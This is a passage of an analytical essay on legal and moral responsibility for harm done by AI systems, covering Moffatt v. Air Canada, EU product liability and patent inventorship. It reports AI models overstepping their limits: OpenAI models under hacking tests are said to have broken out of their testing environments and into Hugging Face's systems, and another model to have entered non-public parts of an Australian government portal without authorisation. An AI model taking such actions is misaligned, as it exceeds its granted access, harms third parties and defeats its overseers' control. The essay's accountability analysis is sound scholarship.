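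A driver who has his first seizure and hits a fence has caused the damage, but he isn't to blame, and his insurer pays. A restaurant owner who apologises for a waiter's rudeness and cancels the bill is answering and paying for something she didn't do and couldn't have prevented.

News reports often switch between senses of "responsible". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that, according to OpenAI, two of its models "were responsible" for an attack on another company. Three sentences later, the report described OpenAI itself as responsible. Both statements can be true if the models caused the attack and the company has to answer for it.

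For most of his paper, Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. His argument works best for blame. If everyone took proper care and the harm was of a kind nobody could foresee, nobody deserves blame for it. But this also happens without learning machines. In another of his examples, a technician on Earth, working with long radio delays, steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm and loses it in a hole. Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost.

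So learning machines could make a familiar kind of case much more common, but they don't create a new kind. If people who got bad advice kept hearing that nobody was at fault, they would have good reason to want different rules.

### What a machine could bear

A language model can cause harm. It could also pay for that harm, in a sense, if a law required every AI agent to have its own insurance or fund, though people would have to put the money in. The opinion article *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) argues that holding companies liable doesn't cover agents with no owner, and calls for an AI credit system. It would be hard to sue over harm from an ownerless agent, as it is with an abandoned mine, but in both cases somebody made the thing and then abandoned it.

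It is harder to see how a model could be answerable. If the woman had paid a tax adviser, she could have gone back and asked what went wrong. The adviser might have looked at her notes and admitted that she never read the second page. The adviser's professional body could have suspended her, and knowing this beforehand would have given her a reason to read carefully.

The model can produce an explanation too, but it may be no more accurate than Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59. A new conversation contains nothing about the old one unless the harness saves that information. Engineers can retrain the model on its mistake, which may well improve its next reply. Retraining is more like repairing a machine than disciplining a professional, because we have no good evidence that a current model has anything to lose.

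Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, gives a general reason for this difference. People who commit themselves to a claim take a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction them, and they bear the consequences. Fenoglio argues that making a model more capable wouldn't bring it any closer to having such a place, because having one isn't an ability that a test could detect. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine that place. Law has done something like this for companies, but a company has property that a court can seize and directors a judge can question.

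On this view, the tax calculator can't answer for what it does either. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while people set its objectives and limits. The term doesn't imply that the system has human-like intentions or moral responsibility. As far as responsibility goes, it seems to describe current agents fairly, and someone who accepts it can still think these agents know more tax law than most advisers.

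### An airline and its chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to the airline's website to book return flights from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the website's chatbot, someone who had already travelled could still apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. The reply also linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for the flights and applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

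Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because he thought it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In his view, the chatbot was part of the website, Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. He calculated that the flights should have cost $979.48 and awarded Moffatt the $650.88 paid above that. With interest and fees, the airline had to pay $812.02.

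Barry Sookman (2024) calls the decision an incremental development, because earlier law had focused on automated tools that people programmed in advance. The step may be even smaller than he suggests, because Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. It could have been a trained model or a script not much more sophisticated than ELIZA. Rivers could decide the case without knowing which, because he considered whether the airline had taken care over what it told customers, not whether it could have predicted a particular sentence.

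The decision also mentions no evidence about how Air Canada had tested the chatbot. So in practice, Rivers came quite close to making the airline answer for any misleading statement on its site. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims ruling, and an airline that brought evidence of careful testing might do better.

### What OpenAI admitted

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said OpenAI contacted the company to take responsibility, according to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

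OpenAI's wording is more mixed. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) conceded that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signals should have led to a faster response. It also described the incident as evidence that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". At a security conference earlier that month, OpenAI staff said several times that the AI had acted in a way the company "did not intend" (Fortune, 2026). One critic told Straight Arrow News that such language blames the model instead of the company.

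Quite possibly no human directed the attack, but this settles only one of the four questions. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour rather than managers' decisions could end up building OpenAI's defence for it. OpenAI had chosen to run the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Axios also reports, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. Those signs make it harder for OpenAI to argue that it couldn't have known of the risk.

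The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* suggests that what OpenAI owes depends on whether a machine escaped on its own or an engineer set up a test badly. The difference matters for blame, but probably less for whether OpenAI owes an apology and compensation. A dog's owner owes the neighbours both if it kills their chickens, even if nobody knew it could open the gate.

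TechSpot reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the models did and to provide a large amount of computing power for building defences. The records would serve as an account of what happened, and the computing power as something like compensation. Delangue didn't start with a lawsuit, and OpenAI could agree to both requests without anyone proving that it was to blame.

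A public-interest law group did sue, alleging that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own case. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI chose to test models in a flawed environment when it knew they were dangerous. He is in effect giving two of the replies to Matthias, that people can foresee a kind of harm and that using the machine is a choice.

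Bonta wants the court to order better monitoring and safer testing, and seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. Grande (2026), in *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*, reports that the suit, whose claims are still only allegations, covers at least 80 other incidents. If the court counted each incident as one violation, the penalties would total about $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but it might count many more violations.

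### A breach in Australia

On 18 June 2026, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI model that was researching Australian spending on medicines got into non-public parts of a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. The company said the model "took actions that we had not authorised it to take" (Edison, *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*).

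On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reproduces the opening statement that OpenAI released beforehand. In it, Kwon says that the models accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to", that this should not have happened, and that "we also should have handled our response better". Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying at the hearing, "We should have handled our responsibilities better." Kwon admits more in the second version than in the first, since a company can handle its response badly without having been at fault for the breach.

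Part of the apology was for how people at OpenAI reported the breach. OpenAI learned of it in August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after it happened, when it wrote to a public email address. There is no responsibility gap here, because people knew about the breach and waited to report it.

The breach itself is a better example for Matthias. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent broke no current law, and OpenAI will probably face no consequences. The federal police said they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so they hadn't ruled one out. Hacking offences generally require a person who meant to get in without permission. If nobody at the company meant to, and the model can't stand trial, the criminal law does have a gap.

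Legislators can close the gap by making it a crime to fail to prevent such incidents. In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and began considering an offence of this kind. Under a similar offence in Britain's Bribery Act of 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Managers can control their precautions even when they can't control everything an employee or agent does, so an offence like this is consistent with the premise that responsibility requires control.

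The planned law would still leave hard questions for prosecutors. Edison notes that the government hasn't decided how much a company must have known, or how careless it must have been. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the law would also make AI companies report breaches and set up a regulator that could impose penalties. The government intends to introduce the law in 2027.

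In the United States, two senators announced an AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the bill would expose both the companies that build agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. One large provider's contract makes its business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes by its AI. A contract can determine which of the two companies pays in the end, but the woman with the fine never signed it, and it doesn't change who trained the model or who didn't read its replies.

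### Proving a defect that nobody can find

Even with the law on her side, someone who sues over a trained model normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, and nobody can find the defect by reading the weights. The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which each member state must write into its own law, addresses this problem for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Rules from 1985 still apply to older products.

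The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Suppose a robot pet like the one Matthias imagined goes on sale in 2027 and injures a child. If the parents have a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. Even with that evidence, the technology may be so complex that the parents find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the injury. They then need to show only that the point they can't prove is likely, and the court will presume it unless the manufacturer rebuts it. The parents don't have to explain how the pet's software works to show that proof is too difficult.

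The manufacturer also cannot escape liability simply by pointing out that the pet learned to gallop after it left the factory. A court has to take a product's ability to keep learning into account. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes, which is nearly the opposite of what Matthias concluded.

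Part of his view survives in a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. But the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, not on what the manufacturer foresaw, and member states can exclude it for some kinds of product.

If nobody can understand how a product works, the directive still treats it as a product and makes it easier to sue the manufacturer.

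The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to their property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the woman couldn't use it to recover her fine, nor could a European passenger in Moffatt's position recover a fare. Hugging Face couldn't use it either, because it is a company. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, so people with other kinds of loss mostly depend on national law.

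### Who gets the credit

A trained model can also produce something valuable that nobody foresaw, and then people may disagree about who deserves the credit. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, named his AI system as the inventor of a drink container and a flashing light. In 2022 a US appeals court held, in a case he brought, that only a human can be an inventor under patent law.

That left open how much a person has to contribute when she works with a model. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office adapted a test for joint inventors, which required the person to make a significant contribution. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025. The replacement treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment and research databases, and applies the same test as for any other invention. A person must have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent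 idea of the complete, working invention.

If a chemist works out the formula for an adhesive that holds under water and uses a model to calculate how strong it will be, she is the inventor. If she types one sentence and the model supplies the whole recipe, it is much less clear that she is. She has a definite idea of the adhesive after reading the reply, but it is hard to say that she formed that idea. If no person conceived the adhesive, nobody can validly patent it. This is a gap too, but a fairly harmless one, because other people can then make the adhesive freely, whereas a harm that nobody answers for leaves someone worse off.

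The guidance doesn't bind the courts or settle whether the model understands chemistry. The model would count as an instrument under the guidance even if it were a far better chemist than its user, and whether or not anyone could read its weights. Patent law requires an inventor who can make promises. Every applicant for a US patent has to sign a statement that she believes herself to be an original inventor, and she can go to prison for up to five years if she knowingly lies.
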